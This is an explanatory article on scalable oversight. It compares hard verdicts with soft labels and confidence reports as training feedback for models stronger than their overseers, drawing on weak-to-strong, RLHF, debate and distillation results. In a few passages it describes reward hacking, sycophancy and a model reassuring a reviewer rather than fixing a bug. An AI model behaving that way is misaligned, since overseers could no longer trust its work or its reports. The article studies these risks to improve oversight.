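# Should overseers give stronger models graded uncertainty instead of hard verdicts?

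## Four ways an overseer can report a judgment

Developers train AI models partly on judgments of the models' own work. An overseer rates an output, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of what the overseer approved. The overseer may be a human annotator, a second AI model or the judge of a debate between models. Most training uses plain verdicts, such as correct or incorrect, or answer A is better than answer B. But an overseer who is unsure can report that too, and overseers have more to be unsure about as models become more capable than they are. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the wider problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system, which researchers call scalable oversight. A narrower, practical question is how the feedback form should let such an overseer report its doubts.

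Suppose a reviewer checks a program that merges two customer databases. The model that wrote it is a better programmer than the reviewer. The reviewer reads the code, runs a few cases and ends up 60% sure that the program is correct. A *hard verdict*, or hard label, would be the single word "correct", because 60% is more than half. A *soft label* would be the number 0.6, which training uses in place of a verdict. A *confidence annotation* would keep the verdict and add the reviewer's confidence, as in "correct, but I am only 60% sure". An *abstention* would be declining to judge the program.

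The soft label and the confidence annotation hold the same information here, but the annotation has two parts that a developer can use separately. The term *graded signal* covers both kinds of feedback, along with any other kind that carries degrees of confidence, such as a reward equal to a judge's probability.

The 0.6 is the reviewer's confidence that the program merges the databases correctly. The program either does or doesn't, and a colleague might be able to settle the matter in an afternoon. The model might be 95% confident in its own code. Much confusion about graded feedback comes from failing to distinguish the overseer's uncertainty, the model's uncertainty and the truth.

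### Weak supervisors, reward models and debates

Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of training. One is weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model takes the human overseer's place and labels data for a large one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues set up the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained a copy of the large model on the true labels to see how well it could have done. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the large model becomes more accurate than its supervisor. This can happen because the large model may already have learned most of what the task requires, so the labels only need to show it which task to do. The small model gave soft labels (probabilities) on the 22 language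 tasks and a single move on the chess puzzles.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that turned raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect human comparisons between pairs of outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Then they train the first model, now called the policy, to write outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model gives each output a score r, and developers usually assume that annotators prefer output 1 to output 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The reward model's judgments are therefore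 already graded. Annotators often give graded judgments too. Lambert describes five-point and eight-point scales that run from a strong preference for one output to a strong preference for the other, but developers commonly reduce these answers to a binary choice before training on them.

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. This is meant to discourage false claims, since the opponent can expose them. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tried this mainly with human debaters, who had read a long story and argued over a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. Judges gave a probability for each answer before the arguments began and again at every turn, until they chose to stop. A debate run this way normally produces a graded judgment, which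 a developer has to round off to get a hard verdict.

### Where the 60% goes

A number on a feedback form does nothing until a developer decides how training will use it. There are four places to put it.

The first is the target of a loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Let p be the overseer's probability and q the probability that the model in training assigns to "correct". The usual loss, cross-entropy, is

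−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

With p = 0.6, this loss is smallest at q = 0.6, so training lowers an answer of 0.95 and raises an answer of 0.3. A single hard positive verdict sets p to 1 and always pushes q toward 1, although many hard verdicts, each positive with 60% probability, also pull q toward 0.6. This method needs a model that outputs a probability, such as a classifier or a reward model. A policy that writes programs doesn't output such a probability, so the soft label usually reaches it through the reward model.

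A developer can instead keep the hard verdict as the target and weight each example by the overseer's confidence. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) does this in direct preference optimization, a relative of RLHF that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its updates include the factor 2p − 1, which is 0.9 for a 95% preference, 0.2 for a 60% preference and zero for an even split. A model trained on a soft target of 0.6 should settle at 0.6, while one trained on a hard verdict with a weight of 0.2 should still move toward certainty, but in smaller steps.

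Abstention also belongs here, as a weight of zero. The weights don't have to come from the overseer. *Trust Functions* (2026) argues for mechanisms that use weak labels selectively instead of treating them all alike. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model trains on its own answers to questions it probably knows, and on the weak supervisor's labels for the rest. The developer is overruling the supervisor on part of the data, which is different from the supervisor abstaining.

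The overseer's confidence can also set the size of a reward, so the program above would receive 0.6 instead of 1 or 0. A soft target of 0.6 trains the model to match that number, whereas reinforcement learning pushes the model toward outputs with higher rewards. Training would therefore favor a version of the program that leaves the reviewer 80% sure, regardless of why the reviewer became more confident. Michael and colleagues scored their debaters in a similar way, using the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for the debater's side. Moving the judge from 0.6 to 0.8 raises that score from about −0.74 to −0.32.

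Last, the model can read the overseer's uncertainty as text. The reviewer writes "about 60% sure; I couldn't tell what happens when a customer appears twice", and the model reads this when it revises the program. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the debaters could see the judge's probabilities and argue accordingly. With the other three methods, the number changes the model's parameters but never appears in its input, so the model can learn an overseer's habits only gradually, over many updates. A model that reads the doubt can respond immediately, either by fixing the duplicate-customer case or by writing a comment that reassures the reviewer without fixing it.

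### Checking a stated probability

The basic test of an overseer's probabilities is calibration, which means that of all the claims given probability p, a fraction p should turn out true. If the reviewer gives each of ten programs a 60% chance of working, about six should work. But with a sample this small, a perfectly calibrated reviewer whose ten judgments are independent would see exactly six successes only about one time in four, so five or seven would be little evidence of poor calibration.

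A reviewer can also be calibrated while knowing almost nothing. If six in ten programs work, a reviewer who gives each one a 0.6 chance of working without opening the files is calibrated. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) therefore pairs calibration with sharpness, the degree to which forecasts concentrate on particular outcomes. A reviewer who can give probabilities like 0.95 and 0.05 and still be calibrated is more useful than one who always gives 0.6.

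Scoring rules can give people a reason to report what they believe. A scoring rule gives a stated probability a numerical score once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if stating one's real belief gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other statement gives a worse one. The best-known example comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) presented a rule that was meant to give forecasters no reason to hedge or play the system. For a yes-or-no event, the penalty is (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. (Brier's own formula sums over both outcomes, which doubles this figure.) The logarithmic score, for which higher is better, is log q if the event happened and log(1 − q) if it did not.

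The table shows what a reviewer who is actually 60% sure can expect from different statements. The last column shows a tempting alternative, a payment equal to the probability the reviewer placed on the answer that turned out to be true.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier penalty (lower is better) | Expected log score, base 2 (higher is better) | Expected linear payment (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
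| 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | −0.97 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | −1.42 | 0.58 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | minus infinity | 0.60 |

Both the Brier and the log columns are best at the honest 0.6. Brier wrote that under his score a forecaster who claims unjustified certainty is "fooling nobody but himself". The linear score is best at 1.0, so it encourages exaggeration, and Gneiting and Raftery class it as improper despite its intuitive appeal. Ordinary accuracy, which counts only whether the favoured answer was right, is proper but not strictly proper, because the reviewer expects the same score from any statement above 0.5.

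Cross-entropy is the log score with its sign reversed, so a model trained on true outcomes under this loss does best by giving honest probabilities of the truth. When the labels come from an overseer, the model does best by predicting the overseer's labels. Proper scoring also encourages honesty only in the party that states the probability. In the debate experiment, the judges received a log score minus a small penalty for each extra round, which gave them good reason to be honest. The debaters' score depended on what the judge believed, so they had good reason to be persuasive.

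Weak-to-strong research needs one more measure, because "the student beat its supervisor" does not show how much was left to gain. Burns and colleagues introduced the performance gap recovered (PGR), which EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on open models, writes as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

"Weak" is the supervisor's performance, "student" is the strong model's performance after training on the supervisor's labels, and "ceiling" is its performance after training on true labels. If these are 70%, 75% and 90%, the student has recovered 5 of a possible 20 points, and PGR is 0.25. Published values cover most of the range from 0 to 1. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues got 0.23 on a preference dataset by tuning known methods by hand, and 0.97 with methods that AI agents devised. PGR is more sensitive to noise when the gap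 is small. If the ceiling is only two points above the supervisor, a one-point chance change in the student's score moves PGR by 0.5.

A student that reproduces its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of zero. This is a potential problem for graded signals, because a soft label contains more information about the supervisor's judgment than a hard label does, and this may make the supervisor easier to copy, including its errors.

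### The case for grading and the case against

Graded signals may help a model generalize beyond its overseer and make it more honest about what it doesn't know. Ordinary supervised learning offers some precedent. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) credits soft labels with better generalization, calibration and robustness than hard ones, but warns that collecting a confidence figure for every example is slow. Graded signals may help with honesty because they preserve the overseer's uncertainty. If an overseer rounds 60% up to "correct", the training data records an uncertain judgment as a certainty, and a model that learns from enough of these may come to state guesses as facts.

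The fear is that a capable model could use a finer signal for *reward hacking*, which means raising the overseer's score without doing the task better. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes this as exploiting omissions or artifacts in a measured objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the real objective gets worse while the measured one improves. In the reviewer's case, tidy formatting and a confident summary might raise the score from 0.6 to 0.8 without fixing any bugs. This would increase a graded reward but not a hard verdict's reward, since the program had already passed. But under hard verdicts, going from 0.45 to 0.55 would turn a fail into a pass and earn the entire reward, so it isn't obvious which scheme is easier to exploit.

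*Sycophancy* means telling an overseer or user what they already believe or want to hear instead of what is true. Wang and colleagues treat it as one form of reward hacking, in which agreeing is an easy way to raise the score. An overseer who reveals a leaning along with a verdict gives the model more to agree with.

How an overseer reports a judgment matters little when they can check the work. If a reviewer can test a program thoroughly, their confidence will nearly always be close to 0 or 1, where a soft label and a hard verdict are almost the same. Burns and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Reviewers could not reliably judge whether that code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, and judgments like 60% would become common. The overseer's confidence would also be harder to verify and easier for the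 model to influence. Michael and colleagues warn that if annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models merely to sound truthful.

Either hard verdicts or soft labels can mislead a stronger model that is learning to judge programs from a reviewer's labels. Suppose a calibrated reviewer gives each of a hundred programs a 60% chance of working, and about sixty do work. Hard verdicts would mark all hundred "correct" and push the model toward certainty that the forty or so broken programs work. Soft labels would push it toward 0.6 on every program, including those it could already identify as working or broken. Which does more harm depends on how well the stronger model can separate the working programs from the broken ones, which the reviewer can't determine.

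## What a probability carries that a verdict does not

A reviewer who is 75% sure that a program works can turn that belief into feedback in three ways. They can *pass* the number on, so that the training target is 0.75. They can *sample* a verdict, answering "correct" with probability 0.75 and "incorrect" otherwise. Or they can *threshold*, answering "correct" whenever their confidence is above 0.5. Few reviewers would randomize on purpose, but a developer who keeps one randomly chosen vote from a divided panel is sampling. A developer who keeps the majority vote is thresholding.

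Suppose an overseer thinks each of many answers has a 75% chance of being correct. Sampling hard verdicts from that probability labels about 75% of the answers "correct", while applying a 50% threshold labels all of them "correct". A single "correct" looks the same under both methods, but over many answers the 75% can be recovered only from the sampled verdicts. Any comparison of soft and hard labels therefore depends on how the hard labels were produced.

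### The same loss on average

Recall the cross-entropy loss, L(t, q) = −[t log q + (1 − t) log(1 − q)], where t is the training target and q is the student's probability of "correct". The target t only ever multiplies something else, so the loss is linear in t, and the average loss over a random target equals the loss at the average target. A sampled verdict is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages to p. Therefore

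p · L(1, q) + (1 − p) · L(0, q) = L(p, q).

The right-hand side is the loss from passing p on. Its slope in q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so passing p on and sampling from it both have their optimum at q = p. Thresholding a belief of 0.75 sets t to 1, as it would for a belief of 0.51 or 0.99. The slope is then −1/q, so q keeps rising toward 1.

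Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested all three methods on 10,000 small photographs that many people had sorted into ten categories. They trained the same kind of image network on each photograph's vote shares, on a single vote redrawn before each pass through the data, or on the majority vote.

| Training target | Loss against the annotators' votes (lower is better) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
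|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares (passing) | 0.510 | 86.87% | 0.019 |
| One redrawn vote (sampling) | 0.505 | 86.95% | 0.019 |
| Majority vote (thresholding) | 0.728 | 85.70% | 0.070 |

Thresholding lowered accuracy by about one point but nearly quadrupled the calibration error. This makes sense because thresholding keeps the most likely label but discards its probability. A developer who only wants the student's best guess may lose little by thresholding. In *Distilling Double Descent* (2021), Cotter, Menon and colleagues trained large image models on a modest labelled set, used them to label a much larger pool, and trained students on those labels. Thresholded labels worked very well, although soft labels produced better students.

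Training on sampled verdicts is equivalent to training on the probability itself only when averaged over draws, and most datasets contain only one draw per item. A flexible network can memorize that a particular blurry photograph was labeled "cat". When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each sampled vote fixed for 50 passes instead of redrawing it each time, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669, most of the way to the majority-vote result. Sampled verdicts therefore teach a probability only if the developer keeps redrawing them or the model has to treat similar items alike.

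### What the noise costs

A verdict sampled at probability p has variance p(1 − p). At p = 0.75, the variance is 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Averaging eight independent verdicts reduces the standard deviation to 0.43/√8 ≈ 0.15, which is still too large for the developer to reliably distinguish a 75% belief from a 60% one. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 75 verdicts. Reporting the probability itself conveys the 0.75 without sampling noise.

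Probabilities help most when the overseer is least sure. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but only 0.10 at p = 0.99, so an overseer who is nearly certain about everything gains little by giving probabilities.

Removing this noise doesn't improve the belief itself. If the evidence justified only 50%, the average of many draws from the reviewer's 75% belief would still converge to 0.75. Verdicts from eight reviewers who each read the code can improve it, because each reviewer may notice something new.

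The same reasoning applies to a whole dataset. *Why distillation helps* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) studies distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs. It proves that for any fixed student, the average loss on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the true loss whether the targets are true probabilities or labels drawn from them, but that using the probabilities gives equal or lower variance. A less noisy estimate gives the student less opportunity to fit chance patterns in the sample.

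Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, found a large difference between training on probabilities and training on verdicts in one setting. Their student is a logistic regression with d input features that can represent the true label probabilities exactly. Given those probabilities for more than d examples, the student recovers the correct weights exactly. If it instead gets one sampled verdict for each of n examples, ordinary gradient descent leaves it with an excess loss of at least order (d − 1)/n.

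But when only s of the features matter, an algorithm that favors solutions with few features can reduce this rate to order s log d / n. With 1,000 features, five of them relevant, and 100,000 examples, the rate falls from about 0.01 to about 0.0003, ignoring constants. A learner with the right assumptions can make up for much of the information that hard labels lose.

Passing on p can also do slightly worse than sampling from it when p is itself a rough estimate. With only five votes per photograph, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh got a loss of 0.586 from passing on the vote shares and 0.560 from sampling among the votes. Changing the label each epoch may make it harder for the network to fit a rough vote share too closely. But they had only five runs per setting, and none of these differences survived a correction for multiple comparisons.

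### When the verdict is a reward

In reinforcement learning, the overseer's judgment multiplies an update instead of serving as a target. A plain policy gradient takes an output o, the policy's probability π(o) of writing it, and a reward r, and changes the parameters in the direction

r · ∇ log π(o).

Since the update is linear in r, a verdict sampled with probability p(o) gives the same expected update as a reward equal to p(o), but sampling adds variance equal to p(o)(1 − p(o)) times the squared length of ∇ log π(o). Subtracting a baseline from the reward changes neither result, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the verdict for the same output. Replacing the sampled verdict with its probability is an example of Rao-Blackwellization. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that replacing a gradient estimate with its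 conditional expectation reduces variance without introducing bias.

Thresholding the reviewer's probability changes what the policy is rewarded for. When the reward is the probability itself, or a verdict sampled from it, the policy does best by raising the reviewer's average confidence. Thresholding at 50% instead rewards the policy for getting as many outputs as possible above 50%, which creates different opportunities for exploitation.

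Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, used the variance argument to train language models. Their policy writes out its reasoning for a question with a known answer. The usual method has the policy write an answer too, then scores that answer 1 or 0. Their method rewards the reasoning with the probability that the policy would go on to write the known answer. If only one answer is correct, this gives the same expected gradient, with variance that is no higher. Lower variance did not always bring higher accuracy. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 46.9% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, against 47.0% for the same model trained with a separate verifier. The expected gradients are exactly equal because the policy's probability is the chance that its sampled answer would match the known one. A reviewer's 0.75 is only the chance of a positive verdict,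 which may differ from the chance that the program works.

Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With the subtraction alone, the expected update would be the same whether the overseer passed on its probability or sampled a verdict from it. The division breaks this equality because the standard deviation depends on the same rewards, which makes the update nonlinear in them.

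Suppose the reviewer gives one program a 60% chance of working and another an 80% chance. If the developer passes these numbers on as rewards, their average is 0.7 and their standard deviation is 0.1, so the second program gets an adjusted reward of +1. The second program would also get +1 if the probabilities were 0.60 and 0.61. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes the general point that normalizing rewards in a group of two keeps only the sign of their difference.

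Now suppose the developer samples verdicts. The second program alone passes with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the first alone passes with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Otherwise the verdicts agree and both adjusted rewards are zero. The second program's expected adjusted reward is therefore 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.20, which equals the difference between the two programs' probabilities. In this case, normalization removes the size of the difference from the graded signal but preserves it on average in the sampled verdicts. Without the division, both methods give the second program an expected adjusted reward of 0.1.

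Larger groups also distort training, but in a different way. Plain training on verdicts tries to raise m, the fraction of a policy's outputs for a prompt that pass. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes how, in large groups, dividing by the standard deviation changes this objective to 2 arcsin √m. The slope of that function is 1/√(m(1 − m)), so a prompt on which the policy passes 99% of the time gets about five times as much weight as one on which it passes half the time. Training on the reviewer's probabilities instead would produce different weights, because their standard deviation reflects only how the reviewer's confidence varies between outputs, not the randomness of the verdicts.

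Normalization can also damage a model's stated probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict random yes-or-no events, rewarding each prediction with its log score on one sampled outcome. In a simulation, removing the normalization from GRPO cut calibration error from 0.239 to 0.002. For a language model predicting the results of gene experiments, the error fell from 0.292 to 0.036. Accuracy barely changed in either case.

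This happens because all the predictions in a group are scored against the same outcome. When they cluster above 0.5, their scores vary more if the event fails to happen than if it happens. The division therefore shrinks the penalties for overconfidence more than it shrinks the rewards. The effect can vary, though. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents without the division, shows that dividing can sharpen probabilities, flatten them or shift them between outcomes. If a developer knew p and could reward each prediction with its expected score, the same divisor would apply to both outcomes and the honest prediction would still earn the most.

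### How quickly a student can learn the teacher's beliefs

Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, calculated how much a teacher's probabilities speed up learning. Their setting has S possible inputs, A possible labels and n training samples. The teacher draws each label from its distribution for that input. They measured the student's error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the student and teacher give to any set of labels, averaged over inputs. The last column below uses 100 inputs, ten labels and 100,000 samples, and ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

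| What each sample contains | Error in the worst case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The sampled label | √(SA/n) | 0.1 |
| The sampled label and its probability | SA/n | 0.01 |
| The probabilities of all labels | S/n | 0.001 |

With hard labels, the student has to estimate each probability by counting, and the error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Full soft labels give the student the teacher's whole distribution for an input the first time it appears, so the remaining error comes only from inputs it hasn't seen. An intermediate option gives the student the exact probability of each label that has come up, but not how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels. In these last two cases, halving the error takes only twice as many samples.

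These rates are worst cases. If the teacher is nearly certain about every input, hard labels can also reach an error that shrinks like 1/n. The middle rate applies only when there are at least three possible labels, since with two, the probability of one determines the probability of the other.

The student can only learn this quickly if training uses the probability properly. Zhao and Zhu proved that one natural method, multiplying the cross-entropy on the sampled label by the teacher's probability for that label, generally gives a biased student, however much data it gets. Suppose the teacher gives "correct" a probability of 0.75. "Correct" comes up in 75% of samples and gets a weight of 0.75 each time, for a total of 0.5625. The total for "incorrect" is 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625. The ratio of these totals is 9 to 1, so the student learns to give "correct" a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.75.

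In general, the student's probabilities become proportional to the squares of the teacher's, because the method counts the teacher's confidence twice, in how often a label appears and in how much weight it gets. There is no bias only when the teacher's probabilities are uniform or the teacher is completely certain. Zhao and Zhu instead penalize the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's log probabilities for the sampled label, so the student learns to match the teacher's stated probability directly.

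All these rates describe how fast the student approaches the teacher's distribution, which may be far from the truth. A student that exactly matches a mistaken teacher's distribution has zero error by this measure. Menon and colleagues account for the teacher's mistakes in their bound on the gap between the student's training loss and its true loss. One term in the bound shrinks with more data, but another depends on the distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones, which more data does not reduce.

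Their experiments also show that accuracy is a poor guide to that distance. They trained image networks of increasing depth and used each one to teach the same small student. The teachers' accuracy kept rising with depth, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities and the student's accuracy both got worse.

Overconfidence is a common form of this problem, because a teacher that puts nearly all its probability on one label provides something close to a hard label. In *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a text classifier to stay uncertain on difficult examples before using it as a teacher. Their smallest student averaged 92.5% accuracy on five datasets, compared with 88.2% with ordinary distillation. Calibration may not explain all of the gain, since they also used the true answers to move some probability away from the teacher's mistakes.

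### Softness without information

Developers can also soften labels without asking reviewers how sure they are. *Label smoothing* mixes every hard label with a uniform distribution. With K possible labels and a smoothing factor α, the target for the given label becomes 1 − α + α/K, and every other label gets α/K. If the labels are "correct" and "incorrect" and α = 0.1, every program marked "correct" gets a target of 0.95 for that label, whether the reviewer understood the program easily or not at all.

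*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reports that label smoothing reduced a network's calibration error from 0.150 to 0.024 on a set of photographs in 100 categories, because it discourages extreme predictions. Menon and colleagues interpret smoothing as accepting some bias in the targets in exchange for less variability.

But smoothed networks made worse teachers. Müller and colleagues trained one teacher on handwritten digits with smoothing and one without. The smoothed teacher was more accurate, with an error rate of 0.59% against 0.67%, but its student misclassified 0.91% of digits, against 0.74% for the other student. An ordinary network might give one handwritten 7 some probability of being a 1 and another some probability of being a 9. Smoothing pushes the network to give all the wrong labels the same probability, which erases these differences before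 the student can learn from them.

In a more extreme contrast, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept all the annotators' vote distributions but shuffled them among the photographs, so the dataset contained exactly as much disagreement as before. Accuracy fell to 12%, close to chance for ten categories. Ordinary label smoothing, which still gives the correct label the highest probability, reached 85.9% accuracy but had a calibration error of 0.060, about three times the error with the real vote shares. A student can learn where the annotators were unsure only if each soft label describes its own item.

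### An easier target for a small network

Soft labels can help even when the hard labels are true and contain no sampling noise. Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, studied how many neurons a student network with one hidden layer needs to get its classification error below ε. Let γ measure how cleanly the two classes separate, so a smaller γ means a harder problem. Ignoring constants and logarithms, about 1/(γ²ε) neurons suffice with soft labels and about 1/γ⁴ with hard labels, which is 1,000 versus 10,000 when γ and ε are both 0.1. One reason is that training on hard labels keeps pushing the network's outputs toward extremes, which requires its weights to move further from their starting values, whereas soft labels set a moderate target.

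Mandal and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments, which trained student networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was greater than 4. With only four hidden neurons, a student trained on the true labels reached 88.84% accuracy, and one trained on a larger teacher's soft labels reached 95.62%. When they removed the easily confused digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, the gap narrowed, with scores of 93.04% and 95.83%. With eight neurons and all the digits, the gap was less than one percentage point.

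The analysis shows only that these neuron counts are sufficient, so it doesn't prove that hard-label training needs more neurons. It also assumes a teacher that classifies every training example correctly, and in the digit experiments the students were far smaller than their teacher. But an overseer training a more capable model makes mistakes, and the student has capacity to spare.

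## Where an overseer's probabilities come from

A probability of 0.5 on a feedback form can have at least three causes. Each of these items would get 0.5:

- A user asks for a condolence letter, and a model writes a warm one and a formal one. Half the annotators strongly prefer the warm letter and half strongly prefer the formal one.
- A user asks for a program that sorts customers by name. The model's program sorts by surname, and every reviewer agrees that the request doesn't settle whether this is correct.
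- A program merges two customer databases. It either works or it doesn't, but the reviewer can't tell which.

The letters are a case of *disagreement*, where people differ. The sorting program is a case of *ambiguity*, where no answer is right. The merging program is a case of *ignorance*, where an answer exists but the overseer doesn't know it.

For the letters, 0.5 is a sensible target for a reward model that predicts what a randomly chosen user will prefer, although learning which users like which tone would be better. For the sorting program, the model should learn to ask which name the user meant or to state its assumption, and a score of 0.5 teaches neither. For the merging program, the developer should run more tests, find a better-informed reviewer or leave the item out, because training a stronger model toward 0.5 could teach it to imitate the reviewer's lack of knowledge.

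Two further questions can help separate these cases. The first is what probability each annotator would state. Answers for the letters will cluster near 0 and 1, while those for both programs will be close to 0.5. The second is whether more time to investigate would help. It would move the reviewer of the merging program toward 0 or 1, but wouldn't help with the sorting program. Real cases are often mixed. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) treat dermatologists' disagreement over whether a skin lesion is malignant as uncertainty inherent to the task in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. But a biopsy can often settle the question, so at least part of that disagreement comes from ignorance.

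What a probability means also depends on how the developer obtained it.

| Source | What 0.7 means | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | 70% of annotators chose this answer | Many annotators per item | Noise when votes are few; individual doubts disappear |
| One annotator's stated confidence | The annotator's degree of belief | Extra time per answer | Bias, and different people's scales may not match |
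| Repeated sampling of a model judge | The judge gave this verdict in 70% of runs | One run per sample | Every run shares the judge's biases |
| A judge's token probabilities | The judge would write this verdict next with probability 0.7 | One run, plus access to the probabilities | Overconfidence |
| A judge trained to be calibrated | A prediction of how annotators would vote | Annotations and training | Copies any errors in the annotations |

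### Asking people

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) describes CIFAR-10H, a large set of vote shares from 2,571 people who sorted 10,000 small photographs into ten categories, with about 51 judgments per photograph. Wages were $1.50 per 200 photographs, or less than $4,000 in total. Expert judgments would be far more expensive, since 51 reviews of one program would take more than a working week if each took an hour.

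Networks trained on the vote shares were 84.5% accurate on other photographs from the same collection, compared with 83.5% for networks trained on hard labels. The gap grew to two points on less similar photographs, such as a zebra whose correct label was "horse". The networks trained on vote shares were also far less confident when they were wrong, but only slightly less confident when they were right.

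Vote shares leave out each voter's own doubts. If every annotator is 51% sure that a photograph shows a frog, the frog will still get 100% of the votes. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) therefore asked 248 people for probabilities directly. Each participant gave the most likely label and its probability, could add a second label with its own probability, and marked any labels they thought were definitely wrong. Networks trained on about six of these answers per photograph did about as well as networks trained on 51 votes.

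Six answers took longer than 51 votes (192 seconds compared with 92), because an answer took a median of 32 seconds and a vote took 1.8. The comparison would be different for slower judgments, because a reviewer who has already spent an hour on a program can add a probability in almost no extra time.

Much of the benefit may have come from the second label. When Collins and colleagues gave the two most likely labels equal weight, the loss was 1.300, compared with 1.281 when they used the stated probabilities, a difference well within the margin of error. In *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, Sugiyama and Uchida (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that the essential information to add to a hard label is how the remaining probability divides among the other labels, not the confidence in the label itself. But when the only labels are "correct"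 and "incorrect", all the remaining probability goes to the other label, so a reviewer can add only a confidence.

That confidence may be biased. Shinoda, Kaji and Sugiyama (2020) give several reasons in *Binary Classification from Positive Data with Skewed Confidence*. Annotators may have seen few cases, or many cases of only one kind, and drivers rating their own drowsiness may understate it out of embarrassment. In a simulation, they trained a classifier on positive examples alone, each with a confidence. Inflating the confidences, so that 0.5 became 0.81, lowered accuracy to 60.7%, compared with 75.9% for a classifier trained on ordinary labels of both kinds. When the two classes barely overlapped, the same distortion lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

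This setting is unusually sensitive to bias because the confidences are the classifier's only information about negative examples. But Shinoda and colleagues brought accuracy back to 75.8%. They assumed they knew how often a good classifier misses positive examples, then rescaled the confidences until their own classifier missed the same share. A developer who knows how often approved programs later fail could try a similar correction on a reviewer's confidence.

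Comparisons may be easier to give than absolute probabilities. A doctor who can't decide whether a patient's risk is 20% or 30% may still be able to judge that it is ten points higher than another patient's. In *Binary Classification with Confidence Difference*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on such differences and the overall share of positive cases. The method needs that share because a difference of 0.2 fits probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 as well as 0.7 and 0.9. On one set of photographs, it reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% when training used each photograph's own probability. But the researchers computed the differences from another classifier's outputs, so their experiments don't show that people can give differences more easily or accurately than probabilities.

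### Asking a model

When a model judge compares two chatbot answers, A and B, a developer can get a probability from it by asking it to state one, by running it many times and counting its verdicts, or by reading off the probabilities it assigns to the words "A" and "B". The developer can also train the judge to state probabilities that match annotators' votes. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared all four methods on two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

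For each of 1,000 test pairs, the judge predicted what share of ten annotations favored the second answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, produced all the annotations while playing randomly chosen personas. In the table, squared error is the average squared gap between the judge's probability and the actual share, and lower numbers are better throughout.

| Source of the probability | Squared error, Gemma | Calibration error, Gemma | Squared error, Qwen | Calibration error, Qwen |
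|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.185 |
| Stated after written reasoning | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.157 | 0.169 |
| Share of 30 sampled verdicts | 0.122 | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.208 |
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Token probabilities, rescaled | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Trained on 5,000 prompts, ten annotations each | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
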